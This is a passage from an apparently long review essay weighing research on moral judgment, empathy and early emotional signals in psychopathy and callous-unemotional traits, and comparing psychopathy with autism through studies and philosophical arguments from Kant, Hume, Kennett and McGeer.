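Blair and Aharoni's team both relied on the task to identify moral judgments, but the Stanford Encyclopedia gives several reasons to doubt that it can identify them. Turiel based its questions on features that some philosophers considered essential to morality, but philosophers never agreed on how to define morality. The stories are also mostly about misbehavior at school, even when the participants are adults charged with murder. When Kelly and colleagues asked about adult wrongs such as slavery and whipping, people's answers often did not fit the expected pattern. Defenders of the task reply that a useful category can have exceptions, and critics have challenged Kelly's methods.

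Another problem is that Blair's version relies partly on how serious people think each act is. The philosopher David Shoemaker cites a study by Fitton and Dowker in which ordinary children stopped distinguishing moral from conventional wrongs when the two were chosen to seem equally serious. Someone who fails Blair's version may therefore have unusual views about seriousness rather than any particular difficulty with morality.

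It is also unclear whether the distinction depends on emotion. The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that people treat a rule as more than a convention when the thought of breaking it upsets them. If Nichols is right, people with weak emotions should do badly on tests of the distinction. In one of his experiments, participants thought it wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his own glass of water before drinking it, even if the hosts allowed it. Nichols attributed this to disgust. But when Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment, 71% of participants thought the spitting had a bad effect on the other guests, so participants may have been objecting to harm.

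Royzman's team also found that people who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pajamas to work would be wrong even where everyone had agreed to allow it. People have to imagine a place with different rules to give the usual answer, that it would be acceptable. The need to do this could explain why IQ predicted performance among Aharoni's offenders. It explains Blair's result less well, because his psychopathic participants had normal intelligence.

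Sackris goes further in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, arguing that moral judgment is not a distinct kind of judgment. If so, no test could show whether people with psychopathy have a distinct capacity for it. Researchers could still ask simpler questions, such as whether someone knows that an act hurts people and that others will condemn it. These studies don't suggest that people with psychopathy generally lack this knowledge.

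### Is psychopathy a single condition?

Larsen argues that the checklist selects a more varied group than researchers assume, including many people who don't have psychopathy. Only some people who reach the cut-off have shallow emotions of every kind. Larsen also cites reviews, including one written with Jalava and Griffiths, that found little evidence that people with psychopathy lack moral judgment or pose a much higher risk of violence.

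Researchers also differ about who counts as having psychopathy. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes Blair's participants as psychiatric patients legally classified as having "Psychopathic Disorder". Cima and colleagues used a checklist cut-off of 26 instead of the usual 30. In their table, the psychopathic group has an average score of 27.1 and a standard deviation of 8.6. If every member had scored between 26 and the maximum of 40, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 4. Either the table contains an error or some members scored below the cut-off.

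In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong argues that psychopathy is a well-studied clinical construct and calls it "a disorder of moral appreciation". He and the other researchers who tested the 109 offenders concluded that the data do not show that people with psychopathy are unable to know what is morally wrong. So by "appreciation" he presumably means more than giving the right answers.

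If the critics are right about the category, the studies that found normal judgment become less informative too. A group that mixes cold people with merely impulsive ones could give ordinary answers on average even if the cold members did not. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by measuring coldness and impulsiveness separately, as they did in *Rational, emotional, or both?*

### Giving the right answer and acting on it

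Larsen thinks researchers have looked for the wrong kind of difference, and proposes that some people with psychopathy have the usual emotions, but weaker. People with no emotions at all would hardly be motivated to do anything, and people with psychopathy plainly have desires. Those with weaker emotions would still feel that hitting is bad, and worse than talking in class, so they would pass a test that only requires them to judge whether an act is wrong.

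Suppose hitting another child feels like −8 to a typical child, and talking in class feels like −2. To a child with feelings a quarter as strong, they would feel like −2 and −0.5. With nothing at stake in an interview, both children would say that hitting is wrong and that it is worse than talking. But if hitting would win them a turn on the swing worth +3, the typical child would end up at −5 and hold back, while the other would end up at +1 and hit.

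Asking people to rate how wrong each act is might not reveal the difference either, because someone whose feelings are all equally weak could still rank the acts in the usual order and spread the ratings across the scale as most people do. Larsen suggests asking which wrongs should be illegal. Most people think it is mean to pour blue ink into someone's shampoo but would not want a law against it. People with weaker feelings might want fewer acts to be illegal. But they could also have learned from others which acts people usually want outlawed, so a test in which doing right requires giving something up would be more informative.

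Some philosophers, called internalists, would say that the second child has not made a moral judgment, because they think anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. In their view, someone who feels no such motivation uses "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong. Jesse Prinz imagines a woman called Mary who grows up alone, without moral feelings, and then reads all the great moral philosophers. He thinks she can apply their principles but has no moral standpoint of her own until some acts start to feel bad to her. Victor Kumar proposes a middle position, in which people with psychopathy make "proto moral judgments" because they only partly grasp moral concepts.

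This disagreement is partly about how to use the word "judgment". Either way, people with psychopathy can mostly give the usual verdicts, even on dilemmas that nobody taught them. Learning these verdicts seems to require much less concern for others than reliably acting on them does. The studies don't show that someone could learn them with no concern at all, because the participants' feelings were probably weak rather than absent. The participants also grew up among people who told them that hurting others was wrong, so their answers can't show that they would have worked this out for themselves.

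## Which early signals are weaker in children who become callous?

Most people with psychopathy can say which acts are wrong, so ignorance can't explain why they so often hurt others. They may have grown up with weaker versions of the feelings that discourage other children from hurting people. This is hard to test in adults, because years of crime, drugs and prison could also have dulled their reactions. Many researchers therefore study children with callous-unemotional traits, which make later psychopathy more likely but not certain. The American diagnostic manual's term for these traits is "limited prosocial emotions", according to *The anatomy of empathy*.

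Compared with other children, these children might react less to people's distress, take less pleasure in company, or learn less from fear and punishment.

### Distress as a brake

James Blair proposes that people have an innate "violence inhibition mechanism" that interrupts an attack when the victim shows distress. *Cognitive-Emotional and Inhibitory Deficits as a Window to Moral Decision-Making Difficulties* (Zucchelli and Ugazio, 2019) cites evidence that a victim's sad face generally stops aggression in children aged four to seven.

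The mechanism could also teach a child not to attack in the first place. When she hurts someone, seeing the victim look sad or frightened makes her stop and feel bad. After this happens several times, her brain connects the bad feeling with what she did just before, such as snatching or hitting. Eventually the thought of hitting somebody feels bad even when nobody is crying.

A child with a weak reaction to distress would learn less from each episode. In the simple learning rule behind Byrnes's argument about empathy, the value a child learns to give another child's distress eventually matches the value of her innate response to it. If that response is −0.1 instead of −0.5, she ends up with a fifth of the usual aversion, however many people she upsets.

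*Deficits in emotional cognition among individuals with conduct disorder* separates perceiving a victim's distress from stopping the attack in response. Either step could fail. One child may not notice the distress in the victim's face, while another may feel bad but carry on anyway.

### Frightened faces

Much of the evidence for a perceptual problem concerns fear. *Reduced Face Preference in Infancy* (Bedford, Pickles and colleagues, 2015) cites studies in which children with high callous-unemotional traits had trouble recognising frightened faces and showed less activity in response to them in the amygdala, a part of the brain that helps people respond to threats. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* compares adults with psychopathy to people with damage to the amygdala. Both groups have trouble recognising fear, and both sweat less when they expect something unpleasant.

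Blair's theory best explains difficulty recognizing fear and sadness, since these are the emotions that victims show. But *The role of infants' mother-directed gaze, maternal sensitivity, and emotion recognition* (Bedford, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) cites a meta-analysis in which people with psychopathy had trouble recognizing a range of emotions, so they may have a broader problem with reading faces.

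The psychologist Mark Dadds suggests that callous children fail to recognize fear in others because they look too little at people's eyes, which widen in fear. When researchers told such children to look at the eyes, their difficulty recognizing fearful faces disappeared. Dadds and colleagues also watched boys aged five to 16 with their parents. Boys with high callous-unemotional traits made less eye contact with both parents, although their mothers behaved normally.

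Lack of eye contact can't be enough to make a child callous, because many people born blind care about others. Blind children can still hear fear in a voice, however. People with psychopathy also have trouble recognising fear in voices and postures, and looking less at eyes doesn't explain that. Children with callous traits may look less at eyes because what they see there matters less to them.

Studies of babies can help show which comes first. *Callous–Unemotional Traits and Their Association with Neurodevelopmental Disorders* describes one in which a caregiver pretended to hurt her knee and an experimenter struggled to reach some toys. Babies aged 11 to 20 months who paid less attention to negative faces, especially angry ones, showed less empathy and helped less. By that age, though, they already had at least 11 months of experience with people.

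Experience can also weaken the response to distress. Zucchelli and Ugazio describe an experiment in which people who had just watched five minutes of violent video rated others' pain as less severe. They also cite research on children who live with violence, some of whom become emotionally numb to cope. A muted reaction in a ten-year-old is therefore weak evidence that the reaction was muted from birth.

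### Empathy on request

Some people with psychopathy seem to respond to others' feelings when someone asks them to. Harma Meffert and colleagues showed psychopathic offenders films of two people touching hands in a loving, dismissive, painful or neutral way (University of Groningen, *People with psychopathy can empathize with others*, 2013). A researcher also touched the participants' hands in similar ways to find out which brain regions respond to such contact.

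When offenders with psychopathy simply watched films of other people, brain regions involved in movement, emotion and touch were less active than in a comparison group. When the researchers asked them to empathise with the people in the films, the difference almost disappeared. Meffert and colleagues concluded that people with psychopathy can empathise but do so less automatically.

Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, found something similar in 67 people on probation or parole, 15 of whom reached the usual cut-off for psychopathy. Participants looked at unpleasant pictures, such as snakes, dead bodies and people crying. Sometimes they just watched, and sometimes they tried to strengthen or weaken their feelings. The 15 people with psychopathy had weaker brain responses than the others when they just watched, but Shane and Groat found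 no brain region in which they responded less than the others when both groups tried to feel more.

One group had just 15 people, so the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The three groups also reported similarly strong feelings, even when they were just watching, so it isn't clear that weaker brain activity meant weaker emotion. People who can deliberately produce a reaction to a snake may also still not react to someone crying.

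In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) showed 121 male prisoners photographs of accidents, such as a finger caught in a door, and asked them to imagine the accidents happening to themselves or to someone else. The 37 prisoners with psychopathy had a stronger response in the anterior insula than those with low scores on the psychopathy checklist when they imagined themselves being hurt, but a weaker response when they imagined someone else being hurt.

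The male prisoners' brains responded strongly when they imagined their own finger being crushed, but less strongly when they imagined it happening to someone else. This poses a problem for simulation theorists who attribute a lack of concern for others to weak feelings of one's own. However, the same brain regions respond in people who have never felt pain, so the scans can't show how much the prisoners would have suffered or cared.

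The study by Decety and colleagues may have had a different result from Meffert's because the instructions were different. Meffert's team asked participants to empathise. Decety's team told prisoners to "imagine that these situations are happening to someone else", which people can do without trying to feel anything, and this did not produce a normal response.

A response that people can produce on request is a promising target for therapy, but it would contribute much less to moral learning in childhood, because nobody reminds a toddler to empathise just before she bites her brother. Her parents may tell her afterwards to look at how upset he is, which might help a child who needs prompting, but other children learn from the distress they cause every time, without being told.

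### Faces and laughter

Babies can't say whether they enjoy company, so researchers look at what holds their attention. In a 2015 study by Bedford and colleagues, an examiner held each of 213 five-week-old babies and scored how well the baby followed a moving face and a moving red ball. When the children were two and a half, their parents answered questions about their behavior, such as whether the child helped when someone was hurt, felt guilty after doing wrong, or was cruel to animals.

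Babies who had shown less preference for the face later had more callous traits. Babies whose preference was one standard deviation below average later scored, on average, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation higher on callous traits, so the test is a weak predictor for any one child. The link remained when the researchers accounted for poverty, smoking in pregnancy and the mother's antisocial traits.

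Children had more callous traits if, as babies, they had followed the face less well or the ball better, and the two effects were about equally strong. A strong interest in objects might therefore explain the result just as well as a weak interest in people. Following a face is also different from enjoying it, so a baby who loves being cuddled could still have a weak inborn system for directing attention to faces.

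The 2017 study by Bedford and colleagues did not find the same simple link in another group of children, from a sample of 206 families. How much six-month-old babies looked at their mothers during two minutes of play had almost no overall relationship with callous behavior at age seven. Babies who looked less became more callous if their mothers were less warm and responsive, but the study found no such link when mothers were more responsive.

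The children in the 2017 study were also tested on recognising emotions at age six. Those who scored lower were more callous at seven, but how much they had looked at their mothers as babies did not predict their scores. This counts against the idea that callous children never learn to read feelings because they looked too little at faces. The first result could still be right, though, because it came from five-week-olds following a stranger's face rather than six-month-olds playing with their mothers.

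*Reduced Laughter Contagion in Boys at Risk for Psychopathy* (O'Nions, Lima and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to measuring pleasure in other people's company. The study included 93 boys aged 11 to 16: 32 with disruptive behavior and high callous-unemotional traits, 30 with disruptive behavior and low callous-unemotional traits, and 31 who were typically developing. The boys listened to laughter in a scanner and later rated from 1 to 7 how much it made them want to join in or share the feeling.

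| Group | Average desire to join in |
|---|---|
| Typically developing | 4.15 |
| Disruptive, low callous-unemotional traits | 3.54 |
| Disruptive, high callous-unemotional traits | 3.26 |

The boys with high callous-unemotional traits were less keen to join in with laughter than typical boys, and their anterior insula responded less to it. They could tell real laughter from fake about as well as the others, so they apparently understood it. If ratings follow a bell curve, a typical boy would rate his wish to join in higher than a boy from the callous group about 70% of the time, so many boys in the callous group still find laughter contagious.

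But the two disruptive groups did not differ significantly from each other in their ratings or in the brain areas where they differed from typical boys. Weak responses to laughter may therefore be linked to disruptive behavior in general. They might also result from it, since a boy whose classmates have avoided him for years has had less chance to enjoy laughing with them.

### Admiration and cruelty

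Adults with psychopathic traits seem to enjoy socialising about as much as other people do, but they enjoy treating others well less. Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014), in *Inverted Social Reward*, asked 505 people online about their psychopathic traits and what they enjoyed doing with others. People with more psychopathic traits got less enjoyment from being kind and fair (a correlation of −0.45) and much more from being cruel or using people (0.70). Psychopathic traits were almost unrelated to how much people enjoyed socialising (0.08) or being admired (0.05).

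The link between psychopathy and cruelty is probably inflated. A psychopathy questionnaire includes questions about callousness, which overlap with questions about enjoying embarrassing others. People willing to admit to callousness would probably also admit to that enjoyment. The survey also can't show whether the pleasure in cruelty began in childhood.

If the pleasure is real, a simple lack of response to others can't easily explain it. Someone who enjoys humiliating a colleague must notice that the colleague is upset, and it must matter to them. Brain scans by Decety and colleagues offer weak evidence of such pleasure. When prisoners imagined other people in pain, those with colder personalities had more activity in the ventral striatum, which also responds when people expect a reward. The correlation was only 0.21, and activity in this region doesn't prove that they felt pleasure.

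### Learning from fear

Fear could teach moral rules in a different way. A child who worries about being scolded or sent to her room will avoid whatever led to it last time, and a fearless child will have less reason to. Fear alone might only teach children to avoid getting caught, but it could keep them from hurting people while they learn to care.

*Association of Poor Childhood Fear Conditioning and Adult Crime*, a study by Yu Gao and colleagues, measured fear conditioning in 1,795 three-year-olds. In fear conditioning, a harmless signal repeatedly comes before something unpleasant, here a loud noise, until the signal alone makes the child sweat slightly. Twenty years later, the researchers identified 137 of the participants who had a criminal record and compared them with 274 who had none but were similar in sex, ethnicity and social adversity.

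As a group, future offenders had shown less fear at age three. *'Fearless' 3-Year-Olds Might Be Tomorrow's Criminals* (ABC News, 2009) describes this as "an absence of fear", but also quotes Gao as saying that some people who condition poorly never become criminals and some criminals had conditioned normally.

The test came long before the crimes, so crime can't have caused the weak fear. But crime is a poor measure of callousness. The offences included drug and driving offences, which people commit for many reasons. The study would be better evidence about moral learning if it had also measured guilt and concern for others.

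Some studies of adults with psychopathy have found stronger brain responses, not weaker ones. Schultz, Balderston and colleagues (2016), in *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning*, found a stronger response in the amygdala, which many researchers expected to be underactive. *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population* reports that violent psychopathic offenders had stronger responses than usual in several brain regions, including the insula, when they saw scenes of violence.

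*Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition* suggests one way to reconcile these results with fearless behavior. In the study, offenders with higher psychopathy scores had a stronger amygdala response to signals of something unpleasant, but the same signals held them back less when they appeared during another activity. These offenders seem to have learned what the signals meant, so in Blair's terms the failure would be in stopping rather than in perceiving.

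That result may also count against Millidge's suggestion that people with psychopathy have a general problem learning from rewards and punishments. If their brains react strongly to a learned warning, their learning may be intact. Their difficulty could come later, when they have to weigh a warning against something they want.

### Low arousal

Byrnes conjectures that people with psychopathy have unusually low arousal. If so, several of these differences would have a single cause. Someone whose arousal is always low would get little Sympathy Reward from a friend's happiness and little Approval Reward from a friend's praise.

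In Byrnes's formula, if a friend's misery produces a reward of −0.5 at an arousal of 0.5, it produces only −0.1 at an arousal of 0.1. A person with the lower arousal could see clearly that the friend is miserable but not mind much.

Some evidence supports the starting point of Byrnes's theory. *Neurobiological Correlates in Forensic Assessment* describes low resting heart rate and skin conductance as among the most consistently replicated findings in aggressive antisocial people and people with psychopathy. But the theory concerns arousal at the moment someone thinks about another person, which resting heart rate may not reflect. And if low resting arousal is also common in aggressive people who aren't callous, it can't explain callousness by itself.

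Byrnes also cites the psychologist Martha Stout's observation that people with psychopathy often try to make others pity them. Most people find being pitied embarrassing. Byrnes argues that someone with little Approval Reward can appeal to pity without that embarrassment, and that the appeal often works.

The survey by Foulkes and colleagues fits this less well. People with little Approval Reward should get little enjoyment from being admired, but those with more psychopathic traits said they enjoyed it as much as others did. In a second experiment, with 110 people, more manipulative participants responded relatively faster for a Facebook "Like" symbol than for a symbol of money. Foulkes and colleagues suggest that manipulative people want admiration for what they can get out of it, and Byrnes could reply the same way.

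Cruelty is harder to explain. In Byrnes's theory, pleasure at an enemy's suffering comes from the same circuit as sympathy, so low arousal should weaken both equally. People with psychopathy should then be indifferent to suffering rather than pleased by it. Byrnes proposes a separate drive to feel feared, which might make bullying enjoyable even for someone who takes no pleasure in the victim's pain. He also thinks that people diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder fall into two groups, one with low arousal and one with trouble controlling anger. Either idea could make the conjecture consistent with cruelty, but both make it harder to test.

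### Genes, parents and early brain damage

If innate signals are weaker in some children, callousness should run in families for genetic reasons. Researchers test this by comparing identical twins, who share virtually all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. A 2015 paper by Bedford and colleagues cites twin studies showing that callous-unemotional traits are highly heritable, and evidence that they are more heritable in boys than in girls.

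Genes could raise the heritability of callousness by weakening a baby's response to crying, lowering arousal, or making a toddler hard to comfort, so high heritability does not show which signal the genes affect. It also does not rule out an effect of upbringing.

Adoption studies are useful here because adoptive parents don't pass on their genes. Bedford and colleagues (2017) describe one by Waller and colleagues in which children behaved more callously if their adoptive parents gave them less positive reinforcement. In another adoption study, Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) found that warm parenting reduced the risk children had inherited from their biological mothers.

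If warmth and praise help children with an inherited risk, these children probably find them at least somewhat rewarding. A child with no Approval Reward would have little reason to respond to a parent's delight. But warm parents may also explain more, shout less and hand out more treats, so the benefit might not come from approval. Children could also influence their parents, who may find it easier to be warm with an affectionate child.

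Brain injuries show that a child must also be able to use her feelings. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged in infancy. Although they had grown up in stable homes, they lied, stole and showed little remorse. They also reasoned poorly about moral problems, which people injured as adults usually don't. In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues likewise reported that people with early damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex were more willing to approve of harming others for their own benefit, while people injured as adults rejected such acts as most people do.

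This is probably because adults keep much of what they learned before the injury. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex helps people use feelings in their decisions, and a child without it may feel bad when someone cries but never connect the feeling to what she did. Early damage can therefore produce something like callousness without removing an innate signal. But such injuries are rare and also affect planning and self-control, so we can't conclude from them that problems with this region cause ordinary psychopathy.

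### One weak signal or several?

The evidence is strongest for a weak response to other people's distress. Studies have found it in both children and adults, using both faces and voices. It is also a more direct explanation than fearlessness or a dislike of company for why someone would hurt others without minding. Weak fear has the best evidence of appearing early, but that evidence mainly shows that it predicts crime. The evidence that callous children take less pleasure in company is weaker, and adults with psychopathic traits appear to enjoy parties and admiration as much as anyone.

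These differences could still have one cause. Low arousal might weaken several social rewards, and a poorly functioning amygdala might affect both fear and the recognition of distress. Or different children may become callous for different reasons, and a group average would then make it look as though every callous child had a little of each problem.

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by measuring all three responses in the same babies, for example by playing them recordings of crying, laughter and a sudden noise. If each response were weak in 10% of babies and the weaknesses were unrelated, one baby in 1,000 would have all three. A shared cause would make that combination much more common. Following the babies as they grew up would show whether one weak response is enough to make a child callous, or whether it also takes other weak responses or cold parenting.

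The signals are also unlikely to be completely absent. The studies by Meffert and by Shane and Groat suggest that adults with psychopathy can produce near-normal brain responses when they try. *Fearful Faces do Not Lead to Faster Attentional Deployment* describes a theory that would explain this, in which people with psychopathy take in only what serves their current goal. Under this theory, a mugger focused on stealing a wallet would miss the fear on the victim's face, but could describe it if asked to look.

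The theory can't easily explain why callous boys feel less like joining in with laughter even when all they have to do is listen to it. Some people with psychopathy may therefore respond weakly even when they pay attention, while others can respond more strongly but rarely do. Both groups would learn less than usual from the people they hurt, but prompting should help the second group much more. No group in these studies clearly lacked the response from birth, so we don't know whether a child could come to care about others without it.

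## What does comparing autism with psychopathy show?

Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, describes Jerry, an autistic 14-year-old who disappeared while his family was visiting a Mexican border town. They searched all day before finding that he had walked ten miles back to their hotel. Jerry hadn't realised that they would worry. A boy with strong callous-unemotional traits might also have walked off, but he would have known that his parents would be frantic.

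Both boys would seem uncaring, Jerry because he didn't work out what his family would feel and the other boy because he didn't mind. If autistic people generally have trouble mentalising but have ordinary concern for others, while people with psychopathy mentalise well but have weak concern, the two conditions form a double dissociation. That would mean that concern doesn't require skilled mentalising and that mentalising isn't enough to produce concern.

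### The same tests for both groups

In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010) tested 96 boys aged 9 to 16. They used teachers' ratings to identify 21 boys with psychopathic tendencies (conduct problems and high callous-unemotional traits) and 23 with conduct problems alone. Another 21 boys were autistic, and 31 formed a comparison group.

The boys imagined hurting someone their own age, either in retaliation or to get something they wanted, and rated how much they would care about the consequences. When the aim was to get something, boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less than comparison boys about making the victim feel bad, and more about being the boss. They also expected to feel less bad about their own behavior than autistic boys did.

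In another task, the boys rated how frightened or guilty they would feel in various situations, such as after making a quiet girl cry. Two further tasks tested mentalising. In one, they answered questions about false beliefs in a story about hidden chocolate. In the other, they described cartoons of two triangles that seemed to trick each other, and scored higher if they mentioned the triangles' intentions.

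| Group | Own fear (1–4) | Own guilt (1–4) | False beliefs (out of 14) | Triangles (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 2.90 | 3.35 | 13.93 | 13.75 |
| Conduct problems only | 2.54 | 3.27 | 13.65 | 13.16 |
| Psychopathic tendencies | 2.28 | 2.89 | 14.00 | 12.26 |
| Autistic | 3.09 | 3.43 | 13.20 | 11.19 |

The autistic boys expected to feel about as much fear and guilt as the comparison boys, but did worse on both mentalising tasks. The boys with psychopathic tendencies expected to feel less fear. They also expected to feel less guilt, but that difference was not statistically significant, and Jones and colleagues suspect that some of them gave the answer adults would approve of.

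The evidence that boys with psychopathic tendencies mentalise normally is weaker. The chocolate story was too easy, since all of them got full marks. On the triangles, they scored between the autistic and comparison boys and did not differ significantly from either. With groups of this size, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, and these boys scored about 0.6 below the comparison group.

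*Empathy in children with autism and conduct disorder* (Schwenck, Mergenthaler and colleagues, 2012) found a similar pattern in a larger study of 55 autistic boys, 70 boys with conduct disorder (a diagnosis for persistent aggression or rule-breaking) and 67 controls. The autistic boys had more trouble understanding other people's feelings and perspectives. The 36 boys with conduct disorder and high callous-unemotional traits reacted less emotionally to films about other people, but the 34 with low callous-unemotional traits did not differ from controls.

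Brain scans show less of a contrast. *Neural mechanisms of social-emotional dysfunction in autism spectrum disorder and conduct disorder* (Klapwijk, 2018) describes a study of 23 autistic boys, 23 boys with conduct disorder and high callous-unemotional traits, and 33 typical boys. The boys looked at angry and frightened faces and reported either what the person felt or what they themselves felt. All three groups identified the emotions about equally well. When the boys judged their own feelings, the amygdala responded less in the autistic and conduct disorder groups than in typical boys. Only the conduct disorder group also had a weaker response in the anterior insula.

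The same boys filled in an empathy questionnaire. The autistic boys averaged 36.2 points on sharing other people's feelings, close to the typical boys' 36.5, while the callous group averaged 25.0. On understanding feelings, the autistic and callous groups scored almost the same (34.4 and 34.3), slightly below the typical boys' 36.7.

### Differences of degree

*Dissecting empathy* (Lockwood, Bird and colleagues, 2013) looked for the same contrast in 110 adults from the general population. Participants described triangle cartoons and rated their own mood while looking at emotional faces. Those with more psychopathic traits shared the emotions in the faces less (a correlation of −0.26) but described the cartoons about as well as other participants (−0.05). Those with more autistic traits described the cartoons less well (−0.21) but showed no clear difference in their response to the faces (−0.10).

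The contrasts that suggest a double dissociation are uncertain. If autistic and psychopathic traits were equally related to sharing emotions, a gap as large as the one between −0.26 and −0.10 would appear by chance about one time in six. The same is true of the gap for the cartoons. People who did well on one task also tended to do well on the other (0.40), so the two abilities are not fully separate.

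Younger children fit the pattern less well. Georgiou, Shalev and colleagues (2026), in *Empathic Disequilibrium in Autistic Traits and CU Traits*, asked the parents of 163 Cypriot children aged four to ten about their children's traits and empathy. Autistic traits were associated with poorer understanding of other people's feelings (−0.49) but not clearly with less sharing of those feelings (−0.09). Callous-unemotional traits were associated with both, and more strongly with poorer understanding (−0.46) than with less sharing (−0.23). However, one parent usually answered all the questions, and parents who see a child ignore someone's tears may assume that the child doesn't understand what the person is feeling.

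Part of the result also comes from how researchers choose the groups. Boys are placed in the callous group partly because they show low concern, and difficulty with social communication is part of an autism diagnosis. Concern in autistic people and mentalising in callous people are therefore more informative, because the groups are not selected for them. The evidence for ordinary concern in autism is fairly good, at least when somebody explains what the other person feels, as Jones and colleagues did. The evidence for ordinary mentalising in callous children is mixed.

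Even a clear double dissociation between these groups would not show what happens when an ability is completely missing. In the study by Jones and colleagues, the autistic boys averaged 13.2 out of 14 on false beliefs, and the boys with psychopathic tendencies gave their guilt an average rating of 2.89, where 3 meant "quite a bit". These results suggest that people can care about others without being especially good at mentalising, but not that they could care without being able to mentalise at all.

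### People who are both autistic and callous

Some autistic people also have high callous-unemotional traits, and comparing them with other autistic people avoids many of the differences between a special school and a detention centre. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* (Maguire, Warman and colleagues, 2024) reviews 36 studies, including one by Rogers and colleagues of 28 boys at a residential school for autistic students with violent or difficult behavior. Boys with more psychopathic traits were worse at distinguishing moral wrongs from breaches of convention and at recognising sadness. But psychopathic traits were unrelated to how well the boys mentalised or how severe their autism was.

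Rogers and colleagues call this combination a "double hit", meaning two separate conditions in the same person. Within this group, poor performance on the moral/conventional task was associated with callousness rather than with poor mentalising. The study was small, but its result fits James Blair's finding that even autistic children who failed false-belief tasks could draw the moral/conventional distinction. In a study of 642 pairs of twins, most of the genetic influences on psychopathic tendencies were distinct from those on autistic traits, which also suggests that the two conditions are largely separate.

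It is harder to say how common the combination is. In *Callous–unemotional traits in adolescents with autism spectrum disorder*, 47 of 92 autistic adolescents scored above a cut-off meant to identify the most callous 6% of young people, but only eight of the 47 had conduct problems. Nobody has validated the questionnaires that measure callousness for use with autistic children. One widely used questionnaire counts hiding one's emotions as a callous trait, so an autistic girl with an unexpressive face could score as callous however much she cares. Unexpressiveness is unlikely to fully explain the high scores, since the adolescents with higher scores were also worse at recognising fear.

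Studies have found different results when callous and autistic traits occur together. Maguire and colleagues describe a study of 49 boys with conduct or defiance problems, in which callous traits reduced shared sadness less in boys with more autistic traits. In another study, of 134 younger children with conduct problems, those with high levels of both traits shared others' feelings least. The children's ages and the different measures of empathy could explain the different results.

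### Reason or feeling?

Philosophers have used the contrast to revive a dispute between Kant and David Hume, an 18th-century philosopher who based morality on sympathy rather than reason. Jeanette Kennett takes Kant's side in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002). Bollard describes her argument as a reply to the common view that people with psychopathy are amoral because they lack empathy. Kennett argues that a lack of empathy can't explain why someone is amoral, because autistic people lack empathy too, yet many are conscientious. She thinks autistic people are moral because, unlike people with psychopathy, they have "reverence for reason", a desire to act on reasons that would hold for anyone in the same position.

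Kennett's premise about psychopathy is true only if "amoral" refers to concern and conduct, since most people with psychopathy can say which acts are wrong. Her premise about autism is more doubtful. She treats empathy as imagining oneself in another person's place and then coming to feel what they feel, so anyone who is bad at the imagining should also lack the feeling. The autistic boys in these studies had trouble with mentalising but reported ordinary levels of guilt and of sharing other people's feelings.

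Bollard makes this objection and supports it with an experiment in which parents pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than others to notice, but those who noticed reacted and offered comfort just as often. This could explain why some observers report that autistic children show little empathy even for their own mothers. However, the autistic children who noticed may have been more responsive to begin with. Some evidence also suggests that autistic people share feelings less. In *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism*, 34 autistic people read short descriptions of emotional situations. They reported weaker feelings than controls, both for other people and when they imagined themselves in the same situations.

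Kennett can't conclude that empathy is unnecessary without the premise that autistic people lack it. But reverence for reason could still matter. People with psychopathy often neglect their own future as well as other people's interests, which suggests a general failure to act on reasons. In the study by Jones and colleagues, boys with psychopathic tendencies cared less than comparison boys about being punished for hitting back. Weak fear would explain that finding equally well, though, and Bollard argues that autistic people's feelings for others are a crucial part of their ability to act on moral reasons.

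*Like Minded* notes that Shaun Nichols uses studies of psychopathy to support Hume against Kant. Nichols proposes a "concern mechanism", which produces a motive to help when someone recognises that another person is in distress. It requires only enough mentalising to know that the other person feels bad, and people don't have to imagine themselves in that person's place. Nichols points out that toddlers comfort others years before they pass false-belief tasks. On this account, the mechanism works in autism and is faulty in psychopathy.

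The hammer experiment and the results on guilt fit Nichols's account well. That account resembles Byrnes's Sympathy Reward, because in both a rough sense that someone feels bad is enough to make a person care. The experiment with written descriptions is a problem for both, since its participants didn't have to read anyone's face. None of these studies shows that the mechanism is innate. An autistic ten-year-old has had years of comfort, scolding and explanation, which could also have taught him to dislike other people's distress.

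### Rules and a love of order

Victoria McGeer agrees with Kennett that autistic people can be moral without much empathic insight, but denies that reason alone moves them. In *Varieties of moral agency* (2008), she argues that morality can grow from several kinds of feeling, including concern for other people, concern about one's place in society, and a passion for order and meaning. Autistic people may find the social world so confusing that clear rules, applied fairly to everyone, matter a great deal to them.

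This could explain why the autistic participants in Brazil refused tainted money so consistently. But if a love of order were the only source of autistic people's morality, wearing pajamas to school should bother them about as much as hitting does, and Blair's results suggest it doesn't.

Zalla (2011) gives McGeer more support. Autistic adults in this study distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention, but judged the breaches more serious than other adults did. They also had trouble using the harm done to explain why moral wrongs were wrong. Love of order and concern for victims could both contribute to judgments like these.

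In *Autism, Morality and Empathy*, Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith ask whether autism really challenges Hume. One of their doubts is whether autistic people who follow rules are being moral. Someone might refrain from hitting people just because the rules forbid it, in the same way that she drives on the correct side of the road. If so, her good behavior doesn't show that a person can be moral without empathy.

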